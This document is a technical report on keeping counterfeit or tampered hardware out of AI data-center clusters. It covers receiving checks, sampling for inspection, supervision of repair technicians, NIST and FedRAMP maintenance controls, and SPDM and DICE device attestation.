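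Two memory brands, G.Skill and V-Color, have confirmed that fake DDR5 modules are on sale in China. V-Color described copies with the same circuit board and heat spreader as the originals. It had heard about them from customers and had seen some customers' sales fall, but it had no sample to examine and had received none for repair (黑白, 2026, *DDR5假货国内泛滥！马甲、PCB全复刻*). These accounts don't establish how many fakes there are or which chips they contain.

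Most of these are consumer products, and an operator that buys server memory from its server vendor probably runs a lower risk. But buyers mainly find fakes that malfunction or don't match their labels, so the known cases probably overrepresent poorly made ones. Buyers may never detect a counterfeit that keeps working after upgrades, or a used drive with every counter rewritten.

### From the loading dock to the shelf

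Most of a receiving procedure consists of comparing records, which trained stockroom staff can do without a laboratory.

The operator should begin by buying only from approved sources, as Cisco's *Product Integrity Checklist* advises. This rule would have kept buyers away from Aksoy's storefronts and from most of the fake memory. It would not have stopped every used Seagate drive, because one of the first two dealers was on Seagate's official list. It also does not help if a vendor's own depot restocks a bad return.

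The rule can also be broken by accident. Heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* reports that the retailer Proshop sold two used drives from a batch of ten bought from an unofficial distributor. Proshop said that it now bought only from official distributors, but that these ten drives appeared to have "crept in through automated procurement systems". The purchasing software should therefore reject any seller who isn't on the list. During a shortage, approved suppliers may have nothing to sell, so the operator should decide in advance who can authorize an exception and should put those parts through the strictest inspection.

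Before each delivery, the supplier should send the serial numbers to the operator through a separate channel, such as its customer portal. A packing list in the box is not enough, because anyone who swaps the contents can also swap the list. Staff compare the labels with the advance notice and look up each number on the maker's warranty page. They can often do this without opening the antistatic bag, since the serial number of a Seagate drive, for example, is legible through it. The comparison catches parts swapped in transit and picking errors at the warehouse, and it gives the operator a written record of the authorized replacement. It would miss a substitute with a copied label or a part that someone altered before the supplier recorded its number.

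Next, staff check the packaging and seals. Cisco puts security labels on many circuit boards and on its cartons, where they often overlap the edge of the main label. Most of its optical transceivers and high-speed cables carry holograms, according to Cisco's *Brand Protection*. A missing or torn label can mean that someone has opened the box or that the product is a poor imitation. Intact packaging is much weaker evidence that a part is genuine and new, because Aksoy's suppliers forged the boxes and HPE legitimately packs remanufactured equipment in new boxes.

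The buyers of the first Seagate drives and of the fake Samsung drive all saw minor damage and ignored it. Staff at a busy loading dock will do the same unless they have a rule to follow. A sensible rule is to photograph every box and set aside any part with even slight damage for closer inspection.

Staff can also scan the code on a Seagate label. On a genuine label, it opens the warranty page with the serial number already filled in, while on the fakes that heise saw, the user had to type the number. A more careful forger could print a code that leads to an imitation of the warranty page, so staff should type the maker's address themselves.

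Every delivery then goes into quarantine, a locked area away from both the usable spares and the failed parts awaiting return. Quarantine prevents technicians from installing a part before the checks are complete, and it gives the supplier time to report a stolen or misdirected shipment. If a cluster uses 7 to 24 parts a day and each spends three days in quarantine, the area has to hold 21 to 72 parts. The main risk is someone taking an unchecked part in an emergency, so the operator needs enough approved stock to cover the delay.

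For the bench test, staff install the part in a spare machine with no connection to the cluster and no access to model weights or passwords, preferably an old one, since a bad part may damage it. They read the part's model, serial number, capacity, firmware version and usage counters, and compare them with the label and the order. This comparison alone would have exposed the fake Samsung drive and the first wave of used Seagate drives. If the part has a device identity key, they check that too.

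They should then install the current firmware from the operator's own copy, restart the machine and run a stress test. The update matters because the switches in the F-Secure case worked until their software was upgraded. Reinstalling the old software did not fix them, so it is much better for such a failure to happen on a bench than across a running network. The bench test will still miss a modification that stays inactive during testing, and it may miss wear that has not yet affected performance.

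Staff seal parts that pass inspection in numbered tamper-evident bags. The stock record links each bag number to the part's serial number, supplier and test results. When a technician takes out a part, the log records the time, the person and the work order, and the technician checks the bag and serial numbers again at the server. These checks catch parts swapped in the stockroom and dead parts returned to the shelf by mistake. They can't reveal problems from before staff sealed the bag, and an insider who can replace bags and edit the log could defeat them. Regular stock counts by someone from outside the stockroom make that harder.

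### What each inspection method can find

Operators can inspect selected parts more closely using several physical and electrical methods, the cheapest of which is visual comparison with a known-good unit. F-Secure bought its reference switch from an authorized distributor and had the manufacturer confirm that it was genuine. But the reference was a later hardware version than the counterfeits, so Janushkevich could not tell whether a different brand of memory chip indicated forgery or an ordinary design change. An operator therefore needs a reference unit, or at least good photographs of one, for each revision in stock.

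Visual inspection works best on parts that are easy to open. Removing the heat spreader from a memory module takes little effort, but removing the heat sink from a GPU can damage the GPU and may void the warranty. Cisco offers to verify customers' Cisco equipment free of charge.

Weighing a part takes seconds and needs no disassembly. It should detect an empty box, a missing sizeable component or a dummy module, provided that genuine units all weigh nearly the same. Staff can check this by weighing about 20 known-good units. Weighing would not detect a small chip added to a heavy GPU board, because the chip weighs less than the normal variation between boards.

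X-ray imaging can reveal added chips and wiring without opening the part, and computed tomography (CT) builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. Both work best with a reference image or the original design files. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that X-ray, CT or destructive analysis takes hours to days per part. This limits these methods to small samples and to parts that staff already suspect.

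Electrical tests can cover a whole circuit board at lower cost. One method sends signals of many frequencies into the board's power wiring and measures how much of each is reflected. Adding or removing a component changes the pattern. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tested whether a computer simulation based on the board's design files could replace a known-good board as the reference. They built a test board with 242 components and added capacitors to imitate tampering. In most cases, the measurements differed far more from simulations of a different capacitor setup than from the matching simulation. For a board with two added capacitors, the difference score was about 24 against the matching simulation and over 1,200 against the simulation with five.

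The exceptions matter more for an inspector. One added capacitor belonged to a separate power network and barely changed the reading. Scores for genuine boards also varied with the design, from 21 to 212 on the versions with capacitors. A board with seven capacitors scored only 60 against the simulation for five, so a pass mark loose enough for some genuine designs would have let the two extra capacitors through. Each design therefore needs its own pass mark. A GPU board is far more complex than this one, and few operators could get the design files needed to simulate it, so most would probably have to compare it with a known-good board.

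Power side-channel screening detects changes in what a chip does. The power a chip draws varies slightly with each operation, so altered firmware often produces a different pattern. Thummala and colleagues recorded the power use of a simple microcontroller while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the original firmware and used 400 more to set the alarm threshold. They tested it on 2,000 recordings of firmware with four malicious changes. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of normal recordings, the network detected 93.2% of the tampered ones.

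The researchers also tested the four changes separately. The network detected nearly every recording of the two changes that added computation, but only 53% of recordings of the change that flipped a single bit of the output. It detected none of the recordings of the fourth change, a hidden command that the test never ran, because this kind of test can only check code that it runs.

The zero is odd, though, because about 1% of the hidden command's recordings should have set off the alarm by chance even if the command had made no difference. Practically all of them scored as more normal than the original firmware. Something other than the tampering, perhaps a slight drift between recordings, seems to have affected the scores, and it may have affected the better results too. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so 93.2% is a rate per recording, and the share of tampered devices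 that the method would catch in a mixed delivery is unknown.

False alarms would also take up a lot of time. Suppose the published rates held for 8,000 parts a year, ten of which had been tampered with. Staff would get about 80 false alarms and nine true ones, and each alarm might take hours or days of laboratory work to resolve. The network would also need retraining for each model of part and possibly after each firmware update.

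| Method | Time per part | Main blind spot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison | Minutes | Anything under a cover or inside a chip | Two counterfeit switches, examined by Janushkevich |
| Weighing | Seconds | Small added components | Operator's own trial needed |
| X-ray or CT | Hours to days | Changed firmware | Thummala and colleagues describe it as accurate but give no rate |
| Electrical test of the board | Probably minutes, once set up | Components on other power networks | One simple board compared with simulations by Safa and colleagues |
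| Power side-channel | Minutes | Code that the test does not run | One microcontroller, tested by Thummala and colleagues |

None of the results reported here for either electrical method come from a GPU board, so operators should treat both methods as experimental for AI servers. Thummala and colleagues suggest a sensible order for screening: quick functional tests on every part, then a more sensitive test on those that pass, and laboratory analysis only for suspicious parts.

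### How many parts to inspect

The operator cannot analyze every part in a laboratory, so it has to test a sample. Let f be the share of parts that staff select at random, and d the probability that the test detects tampering in a tampered part. Staff catch a particular tampered part only if they select it and the test works, which has probability fd. If k tampered parts arrive, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − fd)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − fd)^k.

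| Share inspected (f) | Test catches a tampered part (d) | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Chance of catching a single one | Inspections a year, at 8,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 40% | 5% | 400 |
| 5% | 50% | 22% | 2.5% | 400 |
| 26% | 100% | 95% | 26% | 2,080 |
| 26% | 50% | 75% | 13% | 2,080 |
| 100% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 8,000 |

Sampling works reasonably well against a fraudster who sells in bulk. An operator that runs a perfect test on 5% of its parts would need to receive 59 counterfeits to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Aksoy sold tens of thousands of devices, so a large customer that inspected even a small sample would probably have found some counterfeits.

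Sampling does little against someone who needs to get only one altered part into the building. A perfect test on 5% of parts would miss that part 19 times out of 20. A mediocre test on every part does much better, which favors putting most of the effort into cheap checks of the whole delivery. But a test's chance of detecting an altered part depends on the kind of tampering. Comparing serial numbers may catch half of all careless substitutions and none of the skilled ones, and if a test can't detect a given kind of tampering, using it on more parts doesn't help. An operator that fears a state attacker needs at least one test that could plausibly detect skilled work, and should apply it to every GPU, mainboard and network card that has been out of trusted hands.

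The formula is valid only if nobody can predict which parts staff will select. If the stockroom always opens the first box on the pallet, a dishonest employee at the supplier can learn to put a good part in that box. Software should pick the serial numbers to inspect at random after the delivery arrives.

If staff inspect a random 5% of parts and never miss tampering in those they check, an average of 19 tampered parts will still get through before they catch the first, and some of those may already be in servers. When staff find a tampered part, the stock record should therefore let them trace every other part from the same supplier and delivery within minutes, including those already installed. They can then quarantine the parts still on the shelf, take the affected servers out of service and inspect the whole batch.

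## Supervising the people who fit the parts

A part that passes every check in the stockroom may not be the one that ends up in the server. The technician who takes it to the rack to replace the failed part can make a mistake or fit something else, and may be a subcontractor whom nobody on site has met. Supervisors have to confirm that the vendor or operator sent this person for this job, and that the part the technician fits is the authorized replacement.

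### A service visit from work order to sign-off

Suppose a GPU tray has failed and the server's vendor is sending a field engineer to replace it. Before the engineer sets out, the operator opens a work order that names the server, the slot, and the serial numbers of the failed tray and its replacement. The work order also rules out anything the swap doesn't require, such as unplugging a network card or connecting a laptop to the baseboard management controller (BMC), so that an escort can object more easily if the engineer tries it.

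Engineers often bring the replacement part with them, so it skips the stockroom's quarantine and bench test. It is better to have the vendor ship the part ahead or to take one from the spares pool. If the contract doesn't allow that, the vendor should at least send the part's serial number through its portal before the engineer arrives.

Someone at the operator then phones the vendor to confirm the visit, using a number from the contract or the support portal. A number from the email that announced the visit, or from the engineer's business card, may reach an accomplice. The caller asks for the engineer's name and employer, the case number and the time of arrival. The call is worth making even when the operator requested the visit, because someone who has learned of the open repair case could arrive before the real engineer.

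At reception, a guard checks the engineer's government-issued photo ID against the name the vendor gave. A company badge or branded jacket proves much less. Vendors sometimes change engineers at short notice, so a different name isn't alarming in itself, but staff phone the vendor again before the visitor goes any further.

An escort meets the engineer at the door and stays with them until they leave the building. The two list the tools, laptops, USB drives and parts going in, and check the list again on the way out. The operator can shorten the list by keeping its own screwdrivers, diagnostic laptop and approved copies of the vendor's test software on site. If the vendor's diagnostics run only on the vendor's laptop, staff should first disconnect the server from the cluster so that the laptop can reach only the machine under repair.

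The escort compares the serial number on the new tray with the work order while the chassis is still closed. A mismatch found at this point means a wasted trip, but if it is found an hour later, when the server is in pieces and the engineer is due at another site, everyone will feel pressure to accept the part and change the paperwork to match. A tray with the wrong number goes into quarantine, even if the engineer has a good explanation.

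Next, the escort photographs the label, the closed server and then the open chassis before the engineer touches anything. After the repair, the escort takes a second set from the same angles, which should differ only in the tray. An unexplained cable or board would stand out, though photographs can't show anything underneath a heat sink. Investigators can return to the pictures if a problem surfaces months later.

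When the tray is in place, a second person types the serial number on its label into the record, then adds the serial number shown in the management software once the server is running. This person should not see the expected number first, because people tend to read what they expect. Software can compare both entries with the expected number.

The removed tray's serial number should also match that of the failed unit on the work order. If it doesn't, either the inventory was wrong or somebody swapped the tray during an earlier repair, and this may be the operator's last chance to find out. Staff then tag the tray and lock it away, or the engineer signs for it under the RMA number. The tray count has to balance too. An engineer who brought two trays in case one was dead on arrival should leave with one unused tray and, if the contract provides for it, the failed one.

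The engineer, the escort and the second person sign the work order, which now holds their names, the times, the serial numbers, the tool list and the photographs. The server stays outside the cluster until it passes its tests and the verifier accepts the new part.

### NIST's maintenance controls

Most of these steps have a counterpart in NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a catalog of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. Its controls on repair are in the Maintenance (MA) family. FedRAMP, the program through which US agencies approve cloud services, decides which controls a cloud provider needs. FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* sorts the maintenance controls into classes B, C and D, and class D has the most requirements.

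| Control | What the operator must do | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Approve, monitor and record every repair, and check security functions afterwards | B, C, D |
| MA-3, maintenance tools | Approve and monitor tools | C, D |
| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve, monitor and record remote sessions, and close the connection afterwards | B, C, D |
| MA-5, maintenance personnel | Keep a list of authorized people or firms, and supervise everyone else | B, C, D |

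MA-2 also requires a designated person to approve the removal of any part from the building. NIST leaves the content of repair records to each organization, but suggests the date and time, a description of the work, the names of the technicians and the escort, and the components removed or replaced. The list doesn't include serial numbers, so a record could identify the replaced component only as "one GPU" and still follow the suggestion, but it would be useless for detecting a substitution. Operators should therefore require in their own policies that each record include the serial numbers of both the old and the new part.

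NIST includes tool controls in MA-3 because tools can carry malicious code into a facility, with or without the technician's knowledge. In classes C and D, staff must inspect the tools for unauthorized changes and check diagnostic media for malicious code before use. They must also prevent equipment that holds the organization's information from leaving, unless an authorized person grants an exemption. They can do this by verifying that the equipment holds no such information, wiping or destroying it, or keeping it on site. This affects ordinary repairs, because a field engineer may need to take the server's error logs back to the vendor. It is safer for the operator to review the logs and send them itself.

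A vendor may also work on the server over the network before or after the visit. For this work, NIST asks for strong multifactor authentication (MA-4). Class D also requires either that the vendor work from a system with security comparable to the server's, or that staff remove and wipe the component before the work and inspect it before reconnecting it. Remote access matters for part substitution because someone with enough privileges could change a part's firmware after the escort has signed the work order, and the tray would still have the right serial number. Operators should therefore file remote sessions under the same work order as the visit, and read the firmware versions again when the last session ends.

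MA-5 requires the people who supervise unauthorized technicians to have access rights and technical competence. An enhancement, MA-5(1), covers technicians who lack the necessary clearances or are not US citizens. Before these technicians start, staff must clear the system's volatile memory and remove or disconnect all nonvolatile storage. FedRAMP requires the enhancement only in class D, while class C requires only the qualified supervisor. Staff can easily pull the drives from a GPU server but usually can't remove the flash chips on its mainboard. For such cases, NIST lets the operator define alternative safeguards. One option is to move the server to a separate repair room, where the technician can't reach any other machine.

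Electricians, cleaners and cooling engineers also work near the racks. Another enhancement, MA-5(5), requires those without an escort to have access authorization, but none of the three FedRAMP classes includes it. Operators of liquid-cooled AI servers have good reason to adopt it anyway, because plumbing work can bring outsiders within reach of hundreds of machines.

NIST's maintenance family deals mainly with the repair itself, while SR-11(2), from its supply chain family, covers the time before and after. myctrl.tools' *SR-11(2) Configuration Control For Component Service And Repair* reproduces the control, which requires configuration control over parts awaiting repair and over "serviced or repaired components awaiting return to service". Configuration control means knowing the exact state of each part, including its revision and firmware, and allowing only approved changes. FedRAMP applies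 the rule to all components, according to Cloudaware's *SR-11(2) Configuration Control for Component Service and Repair (L)(M)(H)*.

NIST adds no explanation to SR-11(2), so operators have to work out the details. They could reasonably read it as requiring locked storage, a log of every movement and a firmware record for both failed trays waiting for the courier and repaired trays waiting on the shelf. Read literally, the control doesn't cover new spares, because nobody has serviced or repaired them. Guarding new spares less carefully makes little sense, since a technician could take a new or repaired tray from the same shelf.

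### The stricter SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft standard for AI developers that expect attacks by governments. Every system with network access to protected model weights must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area with interlocking doors at each entrance. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Two authorized people must be present at all times (two-person integrity). Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level down, needs continuous escort by someone at the highest level, and the operator must log everything the escorted person does.

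The highest level involves a long disclosure form modeled on the US government's, interviews with the candidate and their references, and a new screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies have limited ability to vet people and may need the government's help.

The draft's list of controls has no maintenance family. The list concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and the draft says that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, so an operator should expect to follow MA-2 to MA-5 as well. The draft's escort rule requires trustworthiness, and MA-5 adds a requirement for technical competence, which a researcher cleared to handle model weights may lack if they have never seen the inside of a GPU tray.

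The combination also creates problems that the draft doesn't yet resolve. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, classing the last two as collaborative computing devices, so engineers can't photograph a repair with a phone. A dedicated camera without a radio might be acceptable, but the operator would need to settle this in writing before the first repair. The protected network also has no outside connections, so vendors can't diagnose faults remotely. Either the operator's staff must do it or more engineers must come in person.

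Before accepting AI accelerators, the operator must test the security features of a sample, checking that each accelerator keeps the host computer out of its protected memory, produces valid attestation and rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a sample size or say whether a single replacement counts as a delivery to be sampled. If staff sample only bulk purchases, nobody will test a tray that arrives alone by courier, and an attacker would prefer that route. The operator should include replacement parts when drawing the sample, or test them all.

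The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, by methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Because these inspections can take days, an engineer could not bring a tray and fit it on the same visit. An operator that adopts this rule needs a stock of spares that have already passed inspection. The operator should also hold the vendor's subcontractors to the same terms, as the draft requires, because the engineer who arrives may work for one of them.

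### The repairman in the Soviet embassy

In 1963, a Xerox technician reportedly hid a camera inside the photocopier at the Soviet embassy in Washington during a routine maintenance visit. The camera photographed each document that embassy staff copied, and the technician replaced the film on later visits. *The CIA's Xerox Spy-cam* (Elliston, 1999) summarizes the fullest account, an article by Dawn Stover in *Popular Science*. Stover interviewed Ray Zoppoth, one of four Xerox engineers who designed the device for the CIA, and confirmed his story with others on the project.

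The CIA has neither confirmed nor denied the operation, according to TechRadar's *The CIA's most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier*. *Spy in the copier gave CIA its coup*, a Sunday Times report (Adams, 1996), says the operation gave the CIA access to virtually everything the Russians copied for most of the decade. The evidence for how the camera got in seems fairly good, since it comes from someone who helped build it. The evidence for how much the CIA learned is weaker. Zoppoth's belief that the agency put cameras in copiers around the world is also less well supported, since he based it on the number of parts the agency had ordered.

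The technician added a part to the copier instead of swapping one, but the case is a hard test for any service procedure. He was the embassy's regular repairman, so he would have passed an identity check. Xerox would probably have vouched for him by phone too, because the company was helping the CIA. The copier's serial number never changed. An escort might have watched the whole job and noticed nothing, since the machine was so bulky that the camera stayed hidden even with the maintenance panels off.

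A list of the tools and parts taken in and out of the embassy might have revealed the camera, because it went in and didn't come out, and on later visits fresh film went in and exposed film came out. An expert from outside Xerox could also have found the camera during an inspection. Similarly, a data center operator could have its own hardware staff, or a different service firm, occasionally open servers that the vendor has repaired.

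The CIA also benefited from knowing which copier stood in the embassy. NIST recommends obscuring the end use of components when buying them, and operators can do the same with spares. If the vendor ships trays to a general stock and the operator picks one at random for each repair, nobody at the vendor can choose which tray goes into which server. To reach one server, an attacker would have to alter many trays, which would give inspectors a better chance of finding one. The work order can still name the tray's serial number, because staff draw the tray from stock before they write the order. This protection is lost if a vendor's engineer brings a tray for a named server.

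### Swapped payment terminals

Shops face a similar problem with the card terminals at their tills. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) warns that criminals try to replace these terminals with ones that send them customers' card data. Some criminals pose as maintenance staff, with toolboxes and work clothes, and may already know where the terminals are. Others send the shop a "new" terminal with instructions to install it and return the old one, sometimes with the postage paid. The standard describes these methods in general terms and cites no particular theft.

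The posted terminal looks just like a legitimate advance replacement. A data center that receives an unexpected network card with a prepaid return label should likewise not install the new card or send back the old one until the vendor has confirmed the exchange.

Under the Council's requirement 9.5, businesses must keep a list of their terminals with the make, model, location and serial number of each. Auditors compare the list with the terminals on the counters. Staff must also inspect the terminals periodically. The Council suggests comparing serial numbers and photographs, or marking the casing with an ultraviolet pen, since criminals often replace the casing to hide their work. Since March 31, 2025, each business has had to set the frequency of inspections through a formal risk analysis.

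The third part of the requirement is to train staff to verify the identity of anyone who claims to be a repairer before giving them access, and not to install, replace or return a terminal without verification. The Council suggests that staff check by asking a manager or phoning the maintenance company.

It is unclear how well this has worked. Cloudaware's *9.9.3 Provide training for personnel to be aware of attempted tampering* shows that the previous version of the standard contained almost the same training rule, so the industry evidently considered it worth keeping. But requirement 9.5 includes no figures on how many swaps businesses have caught or prevented. Even a fall in card fraud would be hard to attribute to inspections, because the spread of chip cards has also made copied card data less useful.

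The device list suits data centers better than surface inspection does, because a server's important parts are inside it. Management software can compare the serial numbers in every server with the inventory each night, which would reveal careless swaps that nobody recorded. Since someone can rewrite a stored number, staff should also read some of the labels on the parts. This is easiest during a repair, when the chassis is already open. The servers that technicians open most often would then get the most checks.

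### What supervision costs

Slowing repairs to supervise them reduces a large cluster's capacity only slightly. At the upper end of the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers needs 24 new parts a day. If supervision adds an hour to each repair, the cluster loses 24 server-hours a day, the equivalent of one idle server. A 12-hour delay to every repair would idle 12 servers, or about 0.1% of the cluster, which standby servers can cover. The calculation doesn't apply to a failed network switch or storage system that stops hundreds of servers at once, or to a small cluster with no standby servers.

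Staff time is the larger expense. If each visit takes two hours, adding one person to each of seven to 24 daily repairs takes 14 to 48 hours of work a day, or roughly two to six full shifts. Under the SL5 draft, a vendor's engineer may need two escorts from the highest sensitivity level, which would double the figure. Repairs that only reseat a part would add to this. Few organizations will want their most trusted employees to spend that much time supervising repairs.

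A better solution is to clear the operator's own technicians to the highest level. Two technicians can then satisfy the two-person rule, with one fitting the part and the other checking it. They also understand what they see, which an escort from the security team may not. However, this gives more people permanent access to the machines, and a pair who always work together could collude. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty for tasks that need two people's approval, and rotation should help here too. Vendors' engineers would still come for repairs that the warranty reserves for them.

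When the only available escort has no hardware training, a one-page guide to each type of repair helps. It can show which covers come off, which cables the engineer unplugs and how long the job normally takes. If the engineer does anything else, the escort stops the work and calls a specialist. The guide won't expose a skilled attacker who hides something during an ordinary repair, but it gives the escort a clear reason to interrupt an expert, which is otherwise hard to do.

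The procedure is hardest to follow during night call-outs, when the vendor's usual contact may be asleep, the stockroom closed and only one guard on duty. NIST allows temporary credentials for technicians who come at short notice, valid once or for a very limited time, but the other checks still apply. For most failures, it is sensible to leave the server switched off until morning, because the delay does little harm. The operator should decide in advance which failures can't wait, and keep two trained people on call for those. If a server is smoking or leaking coolant, whoever is nearest should cut the power at once, and the checks can wait until someone wants to fit a new part.

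FedRAMP's classes C and D also include MA-6, which requires operators to obtain support or spare parts within a set time after a failure. Staff might be tempted to skip checks to meet the deadline, but operators set the time limit themselves and can make it long enough to include the inspection and the phone calls.

After a few thousand uneventful repairs, people start signing without looking. An operator can measure this with drills. An auditor occasionally puts a genuine, tested tray with the wrong serial number on the cart, or sends a colleague to reception as an unannounced engineer, and records whether anyone objects. If staff catch all of 20 wrong trays, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of such mismatches. The operator would need 59 catches in a row to show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence.

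## What a fitted part can prove about itself

After the technician closes the chassis, staff can no longer see the new part and have to rely on the data the server reports about it. Some of that data is plain text, such as a model name and serial number, which anyone can copy from one part to another. The rest carries a digital signature that only one chip can produce. Management software often shows both kinds on the same screen, so an auditor has to find out which entries are signed.

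### Reported serial numbers and signed identities

When a server starts, its boot firmware or BMC copies each part's stored model and serial number into the inventory without checking that they are true. A counterfeit part with text copied from a genuine one gets the same inventory entry. Someone who replaces the BMC or alters its firmware can also make it show any serial number for any part.

A device identity key is much better evidence. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-center hardware, compares it to a "trustworthy serial number" in *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023). The specification requires makers to set up the key in a secure facility. It recommends that the part generate its own key, because a key generated elsewhere and loaded into the part could leak on the way. Makers must disclose which method they use, so buyers can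 ask.

Staff still need the plain-text serial number, because labels, shipping notices and RMA forms use it. A certificate identifies a public key and might not contain that number, so staff should save the part's certificate with its printed serial number during the bench test. After the repair, a signature from the same key confirms that the server contains the chip they tested.

### An SPDM exchange, step by step

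Server parts increasingly authenticate themselves through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. The current version of the *SPDM Specification*, 1.4, dates from May 2025. Suppose a technician has just fitted a network card and the BMC is about to check it.

The BMC first queries the card for the SPDM versions, functions and cryptographic algorithms it supports, then requests its certificate chain. The chain runs from the maker's root certificate to the certificate for the card's signing key. The BMC uses the key in each certificate to check the signature on the next one, and compares the root with a copy it already trusts. A card can store up to eight chains in numbered slots, with the default chain in slot 0.

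Certificates are public, so a fake card could present a copy of a genuine chain. To detect this, the BMC challenges the card with a random number. The card adds a random number of its own and signs a hash of the whole conversation. The card's number prevents anyone from using the card to sign data of their choosing. Signing the whole conversation also reveals whether someone altered an earlier message to make the two sides use a weaker algorithm.

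The BMC then requests the card's measurements, which are fingerprints and version numbers of its firmware and settings. The card signs these together with another random number. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the measurements for the ConnectX-9, a current network card. They include the main firmware, its configuration, its security version and the status of any tokens that unlock debugging functions.

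Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values for its networking products and also vouches for the devices. The values for the ConnectX-9 require every debug-token flag to be clear, so a card would fail the comparison if a depot had left a debug token in use.

GPUs go through much the same sequence. A developer's question on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the steps for the Hopper generation. The main difference is that the request reaches the GPU through the host computer's driver. The verifier must also check that the reference values are authentic. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that its verifier reports whether the certificate behind the driver's reference values is good, revoked or unknown.

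A part's measurements can differ from the reference values even if nobody has tampered with it. On some Hopper GPUs, diagnostics run before a return can permanently switch off faulty memory channels, after which the GPU works normally. According to NVIDIA, this changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so the GPU can fail attestation. Staff should look for the memory repair in the log, update the driver and run the check again. Exempting the GPU from attestation would return the server to service sooner, but it would also hide any later tampering.

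### What the standard allows and what products do

A part can comply with SPDM and still prove nothing about itself, because DMTF makes the certificate, challenge and measurement commands optional. A buyer therefore learns very little from the words "supports SPDM" on a data sheet. The Open Compute Project's stricter SPDM profile requires all three functions and version 1.2 or later, although it only recommends that parts sign their measurements. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, also requires all three functions.

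Shipping products follow these rules only in part. NVIDIA (2025) lists support for certificates, challenges and signed measurements in its networking devices, but under SPDM 1.1, which is below the Open Compute Project's minimum. The ConnectX-9 documentation describes how the card reports under version 1.2 and later, so newer cards may already meet the minimum. Purchase contracts should name the required commands and the lowest acceptable version, and staff should test both on the first unit that arrives.

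### Keys that depend on the firmware

Many parts derive their signing keys with a method called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. It comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also defines the TPM. The chip contains a secret that only its key-generation function can read. At startup, the chip fingerprints the first piece of changeable firmware before running it and computes

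key = K(secret, fingerprint of the firmware)

K is a one-way function. The same inputs always produce the same key, but nobody can work backwards from the key to the secret. Each layer of firmware can fingerprint the next layer and derive a key for it in the same way. If someone alters the firmware, the chip computes a different key, so the altered version can't sign with the approved version's key.

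According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory writes one certificate into the ConnectX-9 card's protected memory. At every start, the card generates two more, which contain fingerprints of the hardware configuration, the first firmware code and the main firmware. The card signs its measurements with the last certificate's key.

A routine firmware update therefore changes the end of the chain, although the card is the same. Operators should store the factory certificate as the card's identity, because a fingerprint of the entire chain will cause a false alarm after each update. DMTF expects the key in a hardware identity certificate to stay constant whatever firmware the part runs. But the Open Compute Project notes that in some designs, a change to the earliest firmware also changes the device identity key. Before approving an update,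 buyers should ask the maker whether it changes this key, or they may mistake a whole delivery of good spares for substitutes.

Certificates can also expire while a spare is on the shelf. The Open Compute Project lets each operator decide how to handle this. Staff should record the certificate's expiry date when a part arrives and use the parts with the earliest dates first, so that nobody has to decide during a night repair whether to accept an expired certificate.

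### Which parts can sign

The table below covers the parts technicians commonly replace. Many of the examples come from NVIDIA, whose documentation for AI servers is unusually detailed. A riser is a small board that connects an expansion card to the mainboard.

| Part | Identity on current platforms | Who checks it | What a substitution changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Signed on NVIDIA's Hopper and later data-center GPUs | NVIDIA's service or the operator's verifier | The device certificate, but usually not the firmware values |
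| CPU | Signed if the processor has a feature such as Intel TDX and the operator has enabled it | Intel's service or the operator's verifier | The certificate behind the signed report |
| Mainboard with TPM | Signed with keys in the TPM | The operator's verifier | The endorsement key, unless the technician moves the old TPM to the new board |
| BMC or plug-in management module | Signed by a companion chip on some platforms, otherwise text | The operator's verifier | The companion chip's certificate, if that chip is on the replaced module |
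| Network card | Signed on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 and BlueField-3 | The BMC or the operator's verifier | The device certificate |
| Switch | Signed on NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch chip and by companion chips in some switch trays | The operator's verifier, through the tray's BMC | The certificate of the switch chip or companion chip |
| SSD | Text on all drives, and a signed identity on some models | Inventory software, or a verifier if the drive supports attestation | The reported serial number, and the certificate if there is one |
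| Memory module | Usually text only | Boot firmware and the BMC | The reported model and serial number |
| Power supply | Usually text only | The BMC | The reported model, serial number and firmware version |
| Riser | Text or nothing | The BMC, if it can read the riser | Possibly nothing |
| Cable | Text on many high-speed network cables, nothing on ordinary ones | The switch or network card | Possibly nothing |

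An eight-GPU server might also have two processors, ten network cards, a TPM and a BMC, for a total of 22 parts that could have signed identities. Google's machines contain more than 100 FRUs each, so on a similar machine roughly four parts in five would have no signature to check, unless the drives support attestation. Many of those parts are fans, cables and memory modules. Risers are cheap, but they deserve attention because data passes through them on its way to a GPU or network card.

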